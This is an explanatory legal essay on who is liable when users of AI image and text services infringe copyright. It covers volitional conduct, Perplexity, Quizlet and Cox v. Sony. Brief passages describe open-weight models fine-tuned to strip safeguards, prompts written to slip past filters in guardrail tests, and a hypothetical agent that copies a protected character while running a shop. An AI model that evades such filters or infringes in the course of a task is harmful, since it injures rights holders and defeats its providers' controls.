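# Who answers for what users do with AI: secondary liability of AI providers

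## The parties, the kinds of liability and a running example

Secondary liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another party committed. The doctrine is much older than computers. An employer can owe damages for a crash caused by its delivery driver, and American courts have held the owners of entertainment venues liable for performers who played songs without permission. The doctrine matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems produce pictures and text and carry out tasks at a user's request, and the result sometimes copies a protected work or contributes to an injury. A court then has to decide whether the user, the company that provided the system, or both should pay.

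Many of the lawsuits against AI companies rest on American copyright law, which gives authors exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display their works. Similar questions about liability arise in the law of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) when a user injures someone with an AI system's help.

### From developer to victim

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the production of an AI output into eight stages. Authors create works. Someone converts the works into digital data, and someone compiles the data into training sets. A developer then trains a model by running an algorithm that encodes features of the data in the model's numerical parameters, or weights. The same firm or a different one may fine-tune the model, training it further for a particular purpose. Most people have little use for a model on its own, so a company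 deploys it in a service with a text box or an app. The user writes a prompt and the service generates an output. The eighth stage, alignment, feeds back into the others. Firms rate prompts and outputs and adjust the model or the service accordingly, sometimes to stay within the law.

Four parties matter for liability. The developer makes the model, the deployer builds a service on it, the user gives the service prompts or tasks, and the victim is the copyright owner or injured person. "Provider" covers both developer and deployer. One company often fills both roles, as OpenAI does by building the GPT models and running ChatGPT. But the roles can also be split between companies, as when Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock offers image models from Stability AI alongside Amazon's own.

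These parties know different things. The developer is best placed to know what went into the training data. A deployer can read the prompt and inspect the output, but cannot track a picture once the user has saved it, and cannot tell whether the user will hang it on a bedroom wall or sell it at a market stall. The user knows what the picture is for but usually knows nothing about the training data. The victim tends to find out last, when the copy is already on sale.

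How much a provider can see and prevent depends on how it releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a range of options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models that anyone can download, modify and share without restriction. The division that counts here is between a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, and an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's further involvement. (People often call the latter "open source", but many developers publish the weights without the training data or code.)

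A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit how many requests an account makes, cut off an abusive customer, update its safeguards, investigate complaints and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses these powers over any copy someone downloads. A developer can publish a filter (any measure that stops a request or an output) along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools trivial for users to disable, and counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Outputs are also hard to trace. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a hosted service can attach watermarks or metadata to its outputs, but someone who runs a model at home can strip out any labelling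 built into it.

Providers that host their models exercise some control over what users generate, but the degree varies widely. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent 1,809 prompts to each of fourteen image models in March 2026. The prompts targeted 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. All eleven hosted models refused some requests, from about 1% for Stability AI's hosted models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, refused none.

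### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

A direct infringer is someone who personally does a forbidden act, such as copying a copyrighted work or distributing copies of it. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) explains that liability is strict, so the copyright owner need not prove that the infringer knew about the work or meant to copy it. The owner must still show that the two works are substantially similar, and the defendant can argue fair use, a defence that permits some unauthorized uses after a court weighs their purpose and their effect on the market.

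Contributory liability applies to a party that helps or encourages someone else's infringement. Since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, it requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove by showing either that the defendant induced the infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement.

Vicarious liability falls on a party that has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, whether or not it knows about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of an entertainment venue whose owner was liable because it earned money from an infringing performance that it could have stopped.

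Contributory and vicarious liability are both secondary, and both require a direct infringement by someone else. This is because running an image service or publishing a model is not itself forbidden under this part of the law, and is a ground for damages only when connected to an act that is. If the user's picture is not similar enough to the original, or if the user has a good fair use defence, the provider is not secondarily liable, even if it hoped the user would infringe. A copyright owner may sue the provider alone, but must then prove the user's infringement in that suit.

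None of this protects a provider that commits the forbidden act itself. If a court finds that the company rather than its customer made the copy, the company is a direct infringer, and its intent doesn't affect whether it is liable. Copyright owners who sue AI companies therefore have good reason to plead direct infringement as well as secondary liability, and providers have just as much reason to argue that the customer made the copy.

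### What a defendant can owe

An American copyright owner who wins can ask for the money actually lost, plus the infringer's profits. Either can be difficult to prove, and *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* of the U.S. Code (2025) lets the owner choose statutory damages instead at any time before final judgment. The court then awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to believe it was infringing.

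Statutory damages are set per work infringed, regardless of the number of copies. A seller who prints one drawing on five thousand shirts faces the same range as a seller who prints it on five, although a jury may consider profits and the need for deterrence when choosing a figure within that range. For a thousand works, the minimum is ordinarily $750,000, and the maximum is $30 million, or $150 million if the infringement was willful. The parties can dispute how many works were infringed. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages* notes that all the parts of a compilation count as one work, but that courts have treated separately produced television episodes as separate works. Many small creators cannot get statutory damages because, as the commentary also notes, the owner must have registered the copyright before the infringement began or within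 three months of first publication.

When a court holds two defendants jointly and severally liable, the owner can collect the whole award from either of them, but only once. One defendant may share liability for the other's infringement without the reverse being true. In a dispute over a floral fabric print, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that an upstream party is also liable for downstream infringement that it causes. The downstream party is not liable for upstream infringement that it did not cause, according to Justia's summary of *Desire, LLC v. Manna Textiles, Inc* (2021). By the same reasoning, an image service liable for a customer's shirts could owe the full award for them, while the customer would owe nothing for copies the service made in training.

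The same decision limits what an owner can gain by adding defendants. The trial court had made five awards for one print. The appeals court allowed only one, because one defendant was jointly liable with all the others, even though the others were not all liable with each other. Judge Wardlaw dissented, arguing in part that the rule creates perverse incentives for litigants. Under the majority's rule, an owner who sued an AI provider and a hundred of its subscribers over a single drawing would collect only one award, so long as the provider was jointly liable with every subscriber.

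Owners therefore prefer to sue the provider. A person selling shirts from a spare room may be hard to find and unable to pay, and a judgment against that person stops only one shop. The provider has a known address and far more money. Its service may have produced images from hundreds of an owner's works, each of which adds to the possible damages, and a court order against it can change what every user receives. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal have sued the image service Midjourney in California. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they are now opposing Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case based on the Supreme Court's March ruling.

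### The plumber on the shirt

Suppose a subscriber pays a monthly fee for a hosted image service and asks it for a cheerful plumber with a moustache and a red cap, without naming a character. The service returns a near copy of a famous video-game character. The subscriber prints the picture on shirts and sells them online, where the character's owner finds them.

Two acts here can infringe. One is making the picture, and whether the subscriber or the provider did that is disputed. The other is printing and selling the shirts, which the subscriber clearly did. If the picture is substantially similar to the original and no defence applies, the subscriber is a direct infringer even if they were unfamiliar with the character, though real ignorance might lower the minimum statutory damages to $200. The direct infringement that secondary liability requires is therefore present, whoever made the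 picture.

The facts are realistic. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They tested 50 characters on an open model, Playground v2.5, which drew about 60% of them when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when it gave only a 60-word description. In newer tests by Hoag and colleagues, prompts that described a subject without naming it produced recognizable protected content 27–28% of the time on average, and the models refused only 7–8% of the time. These figures are a rough guide to the legal risk, because another AI model judged the images. It matched human labels about 68% of the time and tended to report protected content too often. "Recognizable" is also not the legal test. The descriptions were written by a language model told to portray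 a particular subject, so they are closer to what a user would write to slip past a filter than to what someone would write who just wants a picture of a plumber. A provider looking at a single prompt may be unable to tell those two users apart.

Three changes to the story bring out different parts of the law.

In the first, the user names the character. The prompt, which the provider has on record, is evidence of what the user wanted. A provider that tries to block the request can also do so more easily. The two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and most of the prompts they accepted asked for company logos. On services that seldom refused prompts with names, using the name made a recognizable copy much more likely.

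In the second, the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer. No company sees the prompt or the picture, and there is no account to close. The developer's last chance to affect the outcome came before release, when it chose the training data and what to train the model not to draw.

In the third, the user hands the job to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or running code. The user tells it only to open a shirt shop and make it profitable. The agent chooses a plumber, writes the prompt, picks the best picture and lists the shirts for sale. The user has never seen the design. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider may hold a record of every step, though perhaps no employee has looked at it. A character has been copied and the copies offered to the public, but the character's owner cannot sue software,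 so a court would have to attribute those acts to the user or the provider before it could ask whether the other shares the liability.

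## Who makes the copy: the user or the provider

This question comes first because the limits on secondary liability, such as the intent requirement in *Cox v. Sony*, help a provider only if the user made the copy. If the provider made it, the provider is directly liable.

American courts look for the party whose "volitional conduct" caused the copy. With generative AI, that party is hard to identify because the provider built and operates the system, while the user decides when to use it and what to ask for.

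### The photocopier rule

The rule dates from 1995, when a federal court in Northern California decided *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*. A user had posted allegedly infringing material to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and the internet provider Netcom's computers had copied it automatically. The court accepted that copyright liability is strict but still required "some element of volition or causation", and found none where a third party had merely used Netcom's system to make a copy. According to the copyright blog Copyhype, the court was wary of making the whole internet liable for things nobody could reasonably deter. It also noted that a provider not directly liable might still be secondarily liable.

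Lawyers often explain the rule with a photocopier. A shop owner who lets customers work the machine themselves does not make their copies, but if an employee copies a book for a customer, the shop makes the copy, even though the customer asked for it.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, extended this reasoning to a much more complex system. The cable company Cablevision offered a video recorder that stored recordings on the company's own premises. When a customer chose a programme and pressed record, Cablevision's computers made a copy for that customer. The court held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copy, because volition comes from "the person who actually presses the button". It distinguished a request to a human employee from a command to a system that obeys automatically. Cablevision had chosen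 which channels customers could record from, but the court did not consider that choice close enough to the copying to make Cablevision the copier instead.

Courts have since disagreed about whether direct liability requires literally pressing the button. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit read "volition" to mean causation, not an act of willing or deciding. In *ABKCO v. Sagan* (2022), William Sagan had bought a collection of bootleg concert recordings, picked the ones to sell online, and told his chief technology officer to digitize and post them. The Second Circuit, by contrast, held that Sagan was not directly liable because there was no evidence that he had pressed the button himself. Clarida (2025), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, calls this a dangerous oversimplification and contrasts it with a First Circuit case in which an archbishop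 was directly liable after telling a colleague to post infringing texts.

The Supreme Court has never adopted the rule. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the majority held that a service that streamed broadcast television to subscribers itself performed the programmes, even though each stream began only when a subscriber selected one. The majority did not mention volition, but Justice Scalia discussed it in a dissent for three justices, writing that the issue usually comes down to "who selects the copyrighted content: the defendant or its customers". He contrasted a copy shop, whose customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service such as Netflix, which chooses the films it offers and so acts volitionally toward particular works.

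### Perplexity and the newspapers

Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine. When a user asks a question, the software searches for relevant web pages and passes their text, along with the question, to a language model that writes a reply. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025. In its complaint, the Times alleges that Perplexity infringes at two stages, first when it crawls and copies the newspaper's articles, and again when it repackages them in answers that are often verbatim or nearly so.

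Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) disputes the claim about crawling but does not ask the court to dismiss it. On the answers, the company argues that it is in Cablevision's position, because everything between the prompt and the reply is automatic and the newspapers identify no human act except the user's. It also stresses that the users in the complaints asked for "the first five paragraphs", for "exact passages", or for the contents of a named article. Perplexity says that these users were probably the newspapers or their lawyers, and calls their behaviour highly atypical.

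The comparison with Cablevision is good for prompts like those, since the user picked out a work and ordered a copy. It is weaker when the user asks a question and the software decides which article to use. One of Perplexity's examples is "How many bedrooms are in the White House?" Someone who typed that and received two paragraphs of a newspaper feature would have chosen only the subject. Perplexity itself cites *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), in which the Second Circuit found volitional conduct because a system retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested.

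The newspapers reply that Perplexity's own choices caused the copying. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, said in March 2026 that the company does not dispute copying articles from behind a paywall to answer customers in real time. Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, argues that Cablevision's recorder made one copy of one programme that a subscriber had identified, whereas Perplexity made the design decisions to collect text, index it and reproduce it at scale. He expects Perplexity's no-volition argument to fail at the motion-to-dismiss stage, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, but considers its later prospects uncertain. Perplexity can reply that it built a general-purpose tool and that no employee chose any article for its wording.

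Perplexity had already tried the argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reported. It made the same argument against CNN in August 2026, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. As of early December 2026, no ruling on any of these motions had been reported.

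### Barkley v. Quizlet

A federal judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California applied the rule to generative AI in July 2026, in *Barkley and Associates, Inc. v. Quizlet, Inc* (2026). Barkley publishes test-preparation materials for nurses studying to become nurse practitioners. Quizlet is a study site with more than 60 million users, who upload notes and make flashcards. Its AI tools use models from OpenAI and Google to turn that material into study guides, summaries and practice tests. Barkley sued for direct and vicarious copyright infringement, and also brought trademark and unfair competition claims.

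The parties agreed that students, not Quizlet, had uploaded Barkley's materials, but disagreed about who was responsible for what the AI tools then produced. Barkley cited a Quizlet witness's testimony that the summaries in study guides "are not user generated" and come from AI. It also submitted screenshots that, according to a Barkley employee, showed Quizlet's chatbot "spitting out Barkley materials".

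Judge Wesley Hsu granted Quizlet summary judgment, finding no factual dispute for a trial to resolve. He reasoned that the witness's testimony was consistent with a user operating an AI tool. Quizlet's principal machine learning engineer had stated that none of the tools works until the user submits material or selects something another user has uploaded, and Barkley had no evidence otherwise. The screenshots did not help Barkley either, because the prompts asked for new questions "based on this barkley flashcard set". Hsu quoted Scalia's dissent in *Aereo* and concluded that the users had selected the content, so the volitional conduct was theirs.

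The vicarious claim failed on both elements. Barkley argued that Quizlet could supervise its users because it could switch the AI summaries off, but offered no evidence for this. To show a financial interest, Barkley pointed to a downloadable study guide with its name in the title. Hsu required evidence that the infringing material had attracted or kept subscribers, but the record contained evidence against this. Paying users could run the AI tools more often, but had access to the same content as everyone else.

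Hsu also held that Quizlet qualified for the safe harbor in section 512(c) of the copyright statute, which protects services that host users' uploads and remove infringing material promptly once they know about it. Quizlet had taken down 3,881 study sets after complaints from Barkley. Barkley cited the number against Quizlet, but Hsu treated it as proof that Quizlet had complied. At the hearing, Barkley's lawyer added that Quizlet had been unable to identify some account holders, apparently to suggest that the accounts might be Quizlet's own. Hsu refused to consider this because Barkley had not raised it in its written opposition.

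The decision does not bind other courts and may not be final. Barkley asked the judge to reconsider, and that motion was still pending on August 10, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Quizlet wins summary judgment* (2026). Barkley's evidence was weak, so a plaintiff with stronger evidence might do better on similar facts.

Course Hero, another study site that relies on documents users upload, fared much worse a few months earlier. In March 2026 a Connecticut jury awarded Post University about $75.4 million against it. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to how the two companies handled the files. Course Hero removed the university's ownership notices, added its own branding and sold access. But nearly all of the award was for falsifying and removing those notices, which is a separate statutory wrong. The jury awarded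 $114.85 for the infringement itself, so the verdict is weak evidence about who makes a copy.

### When the user uploads nothing

Hsu's reasoning depended on where Barkley's text came from. He wrote that Quizlet was not directly liable because the output followed from a user submitting Barkley's content and asking for it to be processed. By contrast, a subscriber who asks an image service for a plumber submits no picture, and the face, cap and moustache come from a model that a developer trained, probably on many pictures of the character.

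An earlier version of the dispute was closer to that situation. Thompson Coburn's *Quizlet's Copyright Fight* (2025) described the case as a dispute over whether Quizlet had trained its own AI on Barkley's materials. The evidence at summary judgment was that Quizlet built no language models, and that its contracts barred OpenAI and Google from training their general models on what its users submitted. Hsu therefore had no reason to decide who makes a copy when the protected expression comes out of the model.

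Providers will nonetheless quote his broader statement, taken from Ninth Circuit precedent, that operating a system used to make copies at a user's command does not make the operator their cause. Read alone, that would also protect a provider whose user described a plumber and got a video-game character. Owners can answer with the question from *Aereo* that Hsu relied on, which is who selected the copyrighted content. A subscriber who described a plumber did not obviously select the character. The developer can say that it didn't either, since it collected images in bulk and nobody picked out this one, whereas staff at Netflix choose films. *Quizlet* does not settle the matter. Courts elsewhere, including a Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* and Chinese courts in the Ultraman cases, have dealt with models that supplied the protected expression themselves.

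### Other tests

Clarida would replace the language of volition with proximate cause, the ordinary tort rule that limits liability to causes connected closely enough to the harm. Both the company that builds a system and the person who uses it act deliberately, so it is pointless to ask which of them acted by choice. Even if the copying would not have happened without the builder, Clarida thinks the user's independent act typically breaks the causal chain between the builder and the copy. This test depends heavily on the facts, which he sees as an advantage now that software, rather than a person, may start the copying.

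Goranin (2025), in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also understands the doctrine as one of proximate cause, but wants to keep it and proposes a jury instruction for AI cases. He argues that volition complements fair use and secondary liability, though it is not decisive alone, and he considers how a developer's precautions might count. *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) offers some precedent for giving credit for precautions. Employees of a property-listings website looked at each photograph that users submitted and clicked to approve it. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the website was still not the direct infringer and observed that its screening reduced infringement. If courts treated AI filters the same way, a provider could screen outputs without being held to have made the copies itself.

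Pager's *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* comes closest to the newspapers' position. Pager argues that the provider acts volitionally by assembling a library of copyrighted works and making it available for users to copy. In his view, the provider is directly liable if the work was in the training data and the output is substantially similar to it. The user is also directly liable if the prompt was meant to produce expression from a specific work.

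Pager's test would be simple to apply where the training data is known, but it is hard to reconcile with *Cartoon Network*, where Cablevision also decided what was available to copy. It also leaves open who "the system" is when one company trains a model and another licenses and deploys it, since the deployer did not assemble the library. And the test brings the user's intent into strict liability, which is supposed to ignore intent. *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs* (2023) makes this objection with two prompts, "Mickey Mouse" and "a cartoon mouse", that yield the same infringing picture. It argues that because liability is strict, whoever is liable for one of the pictures must be liable for both, even though it may seem fairer to blame the user only for the first.

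The objection is correct about intent, but it holds only if the two prompts play the same causal role. A request that names the mouse determines which character will appear, while a request for any cartoon mouse leaves that to the model. A court could treat the prompts differently for that reason, without asking what either user intended.

Copyhype would go further and have courts discard the button test. It argues that the doctrine is at best an unnecessary synonym for proximate cause, and at worst a search for whoever acted last, which lets a company escape liability by automating its service or waiting for a user to start it. Several parties can cause one copy, but the test counts only one of them. A stronger argument is that courts built the doctrine when secondary liability was available as a backstop. Scalia wrote that its purpose was "not to excuse defendants from accountability" but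 to direct claims to the right theory of liability. Now that *Cox* has narrowed contributory liability, a claim redirected there may fail.

One difficulty with using direct liability to fill that gap is that it is strict, so a provider that took every reasonable precaution would be as liable as one that took none. The intent requirement in *Cox* would then matter little to any company that ran its own machines. Copyhype replies that courts could still exempt internet providers that merely pass data along, and that the statutory safe harbors would remain. Those protections cover Netcom, but they help an image service much less when its model generates the picture, because a safe harbor for storing users' uploads is a poor fit for material that no user uploaded.

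Another approach is to ask what the company built the system to do. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* uses this approach to reconcile *Netcom* with *Aereo*. Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a server, whereas Aereo designed its whole system to retransmit broadcasts. The post finds similar logic in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a computer-access case in which the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the person visiting Amazon's site through Perplexity's AI browser. On this view, a general image service looks more like Netcom, though one that marketed itself as a source of famous characters would not.

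### The plumber, named and unnamed

The tests mostly agree when the subscriber names the character and diverge when the subscriber doesn't.

| Test | Prompt names the character | Prompt describes only a plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed the button (*Cartoon Network*) | The user made the picture. | The user still made it. |
| Who selected the work (*Aereo* dissent, *Quizlet*) | The user did. | Unclear: the user chose a subject, and the developer chose the training data. |
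| Proximate cause (Clarida) | Probably the user, whose specific request breaks the chain. | A question for the jury, with a stronger case against the provider. |
| Source of the expression (Pager) | Both are directly liable. | The provider alone is directly liable. |

In New York the provider has the stronger argument in both columns, because *Cartoon Network* and *ABKCO* bind the trial courts there. California is less settled. An owner can use the Ninth Circuit's causation language to argue that the developer's training, not a generic prompt, caused a particular character to appear. The finding by He and colleagues that "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario would help the owner. A provider that could have discovered this by testing its own model will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. If the prompt names the character, the provider can respond that the customer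 asked for that character.

National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* reported in March 2026 that no court had directly decided whether a user is liable for an infringing output. If volition rests with the user whenever a machine responds to a command, as Perplexity maintains, the user is the direct infringer, even if they did not recognize the character. But the U.S. Copyright Office, when considering whether users own what they generate, has compared prompting an AI system to giving an artist general instructions for a commission. If users have too little control over a picture to be its author, they may also have too little to be the ones who copied it. The article suggests that this defence is weaker when the prompt is designed to draw out a copyrighted work, and advises businesses to keep their prompts as evidence.

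In the case of the unnamed plumber, the provider would argue that the user pressed the button, and the user would argue that the provider's model determined which character appeared. If a court accepted both defences, there would be no direct infringer, and so nobody could be secondarily liable either. This matters less for the shirts, because the subscriber plainly made and sold them. It would matter a great deal to an owner whose character appeared in thousands of pictures that subscribers generated and saved but never sold.

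## Lawful uses, knowledge and intent: contributory liability after Cox v. Sony

If the user made the copy, a copyright owner who wants the provider to pay must prove secondary liability. For about fifty years, the usual claim was that the provider had knowingly helped. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that knowingly helping is not enough, and several plaintiffs suing AI companies have since dropped that claim.

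### Knowledge plus material contribution

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges developed the rules from general tort law. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, starts the history with *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the films to dealers, and theatres showed them. Kalem argued that it had only sold the films, but the Supreme Court held it liable because it had advertised them for showing in theatres. The Court contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller, who is not liable merely for knowing or supposing that a buyer plans to do something unlawful with the liquor.

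In *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), the Second Circuit wrote the test that other appeals courts later adopted. It defined a contributory infringer as someone who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it. A defendant who knew about the infringement and helped in some significant way was liable even without wanting it to happen.

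Courts adapted the test to the internet by asking what a company knew and what it could have done. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster, which ran a searchable index of its users' music files, could be liable if it learned of specific infringing files and failed to act. In 2007, in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the same court extended the rule to any operator that knew specific infringing material was available through its system and could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, but kept providing access to it. Under that rule, an image service would have risked liability if a character's owner had sent it examples of infringement and it had not blocked the character's name, when it could easily have done so.

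### The Betamax ruling

*Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984) limited this kind of liability for companies that sell products. Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some buyers used it to copy films and programmes without permission. Sony knew that some buyers would do this but not which ones, and it had no dealings with buyers after the sale.

Justice Stevens, writing for a majority of five, borrowed a rule from patent law. The patent statute makes a seller liable for supplying a component "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing a patent, but exempts a staple article, meaning an ordinary product suitable for substantial noninfringing use. Without the exemption, a patent owner could control the sale of goods that the patent does not cover. Without a similar limit in copyright law, film studios could have blocked the sale of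 video recorders. Stevens therefore held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses.

He found two such uses. Some copyright owners, including the four major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for people to record their programmes. And recording a broadcast to watch later was fair use even if the owner objected. According to Ochoa, the justices had first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice O'Connor changed sides after the case was argued a second time.

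Stevens left the required amount of lawful use vague. Ochoa points out that he worded the standard three different ways in three consecutive sentences, and that none matches the patent statute. The required amount seems low, though. The appeals court had found that infringement was the Betamax's main or most conspicuous use, and Stevens still ruled for Sony. In 2005 Justice Breyer estimated that about 9% of recording was authorized and considered that enough.

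For the next four decades, courts applied both the Betamax rule and the *Gershwin* test. The Betamax rule prevented them from inferring bad intent merely from the sale of a product with lawful uses, but they could still hold a company liable under *Gershwin* if it knew about particular infringements and helped. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that lawful uses do not protect a company that sets out to encourage infringement.

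### Cox and the 163,148 notices

By 2013 Sony was on the other side of the dispute. It and other music companies had hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to find people sharing songs online. MarkMonitor traced each shared file to an IP address, the number that identifies a subscriber's internet connection, and reported it to the subscriber's internet provider. Over roughly two years it sent 163,148 notices to Cox Communications, a provider with about six million subscribers. The U.S. Supreme Court set out these facts in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

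Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. It sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice. After further notices it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. At thirteen notices the subscriber could lose service altogether. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced statements by Cox employees who did not want to act on the notices because the company would lose revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified.

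A Virginia jury found that Cox had willfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim and ordered damages to be reassessed, but upheld contributory liability. It reasoned that supplying a product to someone the seller knows will use it to infringe was "exactly the sort of culpable conduct" the doctrine covers.

All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven, held that a provider can be contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is "tailored to infringement", meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses. Cox had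 discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not amount to intent.

Thomas gave two main reasons for limiting liability to these two routes. First, Congress usually says so when it wants to create secondary liability, and the Copyright Act does not mention it, so he was "loath to expand" the doctrine beyond the Court's own precedents. Second, the two routes correspond to two subsections of the patent statute. Ochoa replies that the word "only" is new. Earlier decisions had treated each route as sufficient without calling them exclusive, and *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules based on fault. Thomas's opinion does not discuss *Gershwin* or the lower courts' decades of practice under it. His source for the "tailored" route is Justice Ginsburg's three-justice concurrence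 in *Grokster*, which does not contain the word "tailored".

### Sotomayor's concurrence

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a third route to liability, aiding and abetting. At common law, a person who acts while substantially certain of the result can count as having intended it. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because each notice identified only a connection. The infringer might have been anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served smaller internet companies with thousands of customers.

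A company that hosts an AI model usually knows much more than Cox did. Its records can link the account name, the prompt and the picture. Accounts can be shared, but a provider that traced two hundred copied characters to one account and kept serving it would have a harder time avoiding liability under Sotomayor's test than Cox did. Under the majority's rule, the same records would not be enough by themselves to make the provider liable.

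Sotomayor also warned that the ruling would make the statutory safe harbor for internet providers obsolete. Congress created it in 1998 to protect companies that, among other things, terminate repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A company has little reason to meet those conditions if it wouldn't be liable anyway. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything. Sotomayor wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who explained that a more scrupulous competitor had just cut him off for years of piracy.

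Thomas answered that the safe harbor creates defences, not liability, and that the statute forbids courts to hold a failure to qualify against a provider's other defences. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, add that Congress wanted to protect companies while courts were still working out the law, and always expected ordinary defences to exist alongside the statute. Neither answer disputes Sotomayor's prediction about how companies will behave. One early sign that she may be right is that Google dropped a safe harbor defence after *Cox* in a lawsuit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says*, 2026). Dropping the defence also spared Google from handing over the infringement notices it had received, so this may have been a litigation tactic, and it does not show that Google stopped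 removing infringing material.

Congress could reverse the decision. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress might define material contribution in the statute or state what knowledge or intent the law requires. Ochoa thinks the major interest groups are unlikely to agree on a bill.

### Is a service different from a product?

Ochoa's main criticism is that Thomas applied a rule for products to a service. Sony had no further contact with most buyers after selling them a recorder. Cox provided its customers with service every month, could learn that a particular customer was infringing, and could act on it. In his view, the question was whether a provider must end the relationship once it learns that a specific user intends to infringe, and the majority did not address it.

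Cotropia and Gibson reply that the same could be said of the power company, the telephone company and a shop selling network cables. Each may supply a customer who has announced a plan to pirate films, and nobody thinks the supplier should be liable for the piracy. They argue that courts could not administer a rule that treated suppliers of general-purpose technology as accessories to its misuse.

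The comparison suits Cox better than it suits an AI company, because a power company contributes nothing to the content of a pirated film, whereas an image model supplies the character's face. An image service can also refuse one prompt and leave the account open, while Cox's main sanction was to cut off a household's internet access, which even Ochoa considers a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. These are good reasons to treat the two differently, but they do not fit easily into Thomas's test, which depends on encouragement and lawful uses, not on how easily the provider could have acted. Cotropia and Gibson themselves are confident only about companies that transmit data, and regard the position of platforms that host content, such as YouTube, as unsettled.

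Before *Cox*, the argument from an ongoing relationship had already succeeded against AI companies. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss the contributory claim in *New York Times v. Microsoft*. He distinguished the Betamax case because Sony had no continuing relationship with buyers when they infringed, while OpenAI and Microsoft did have one with their users. Awkwardly, this meant that a company that kept its model on its own servers, partly so that it could filter outputs, lost a defence it might have kept by publishing the weights and having no further dealings with users.

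*Cox* removed most of that disadvantage. Cox billed its subscribers monthly, knew which accounts had attracted notices, and still won. A continuing relationship is therefore no longer a reason to impose contributory liability, though what a provider says and does during it may be evidence of inducement. The relationship remains relevant to vicarious liability, which the Court did not address.

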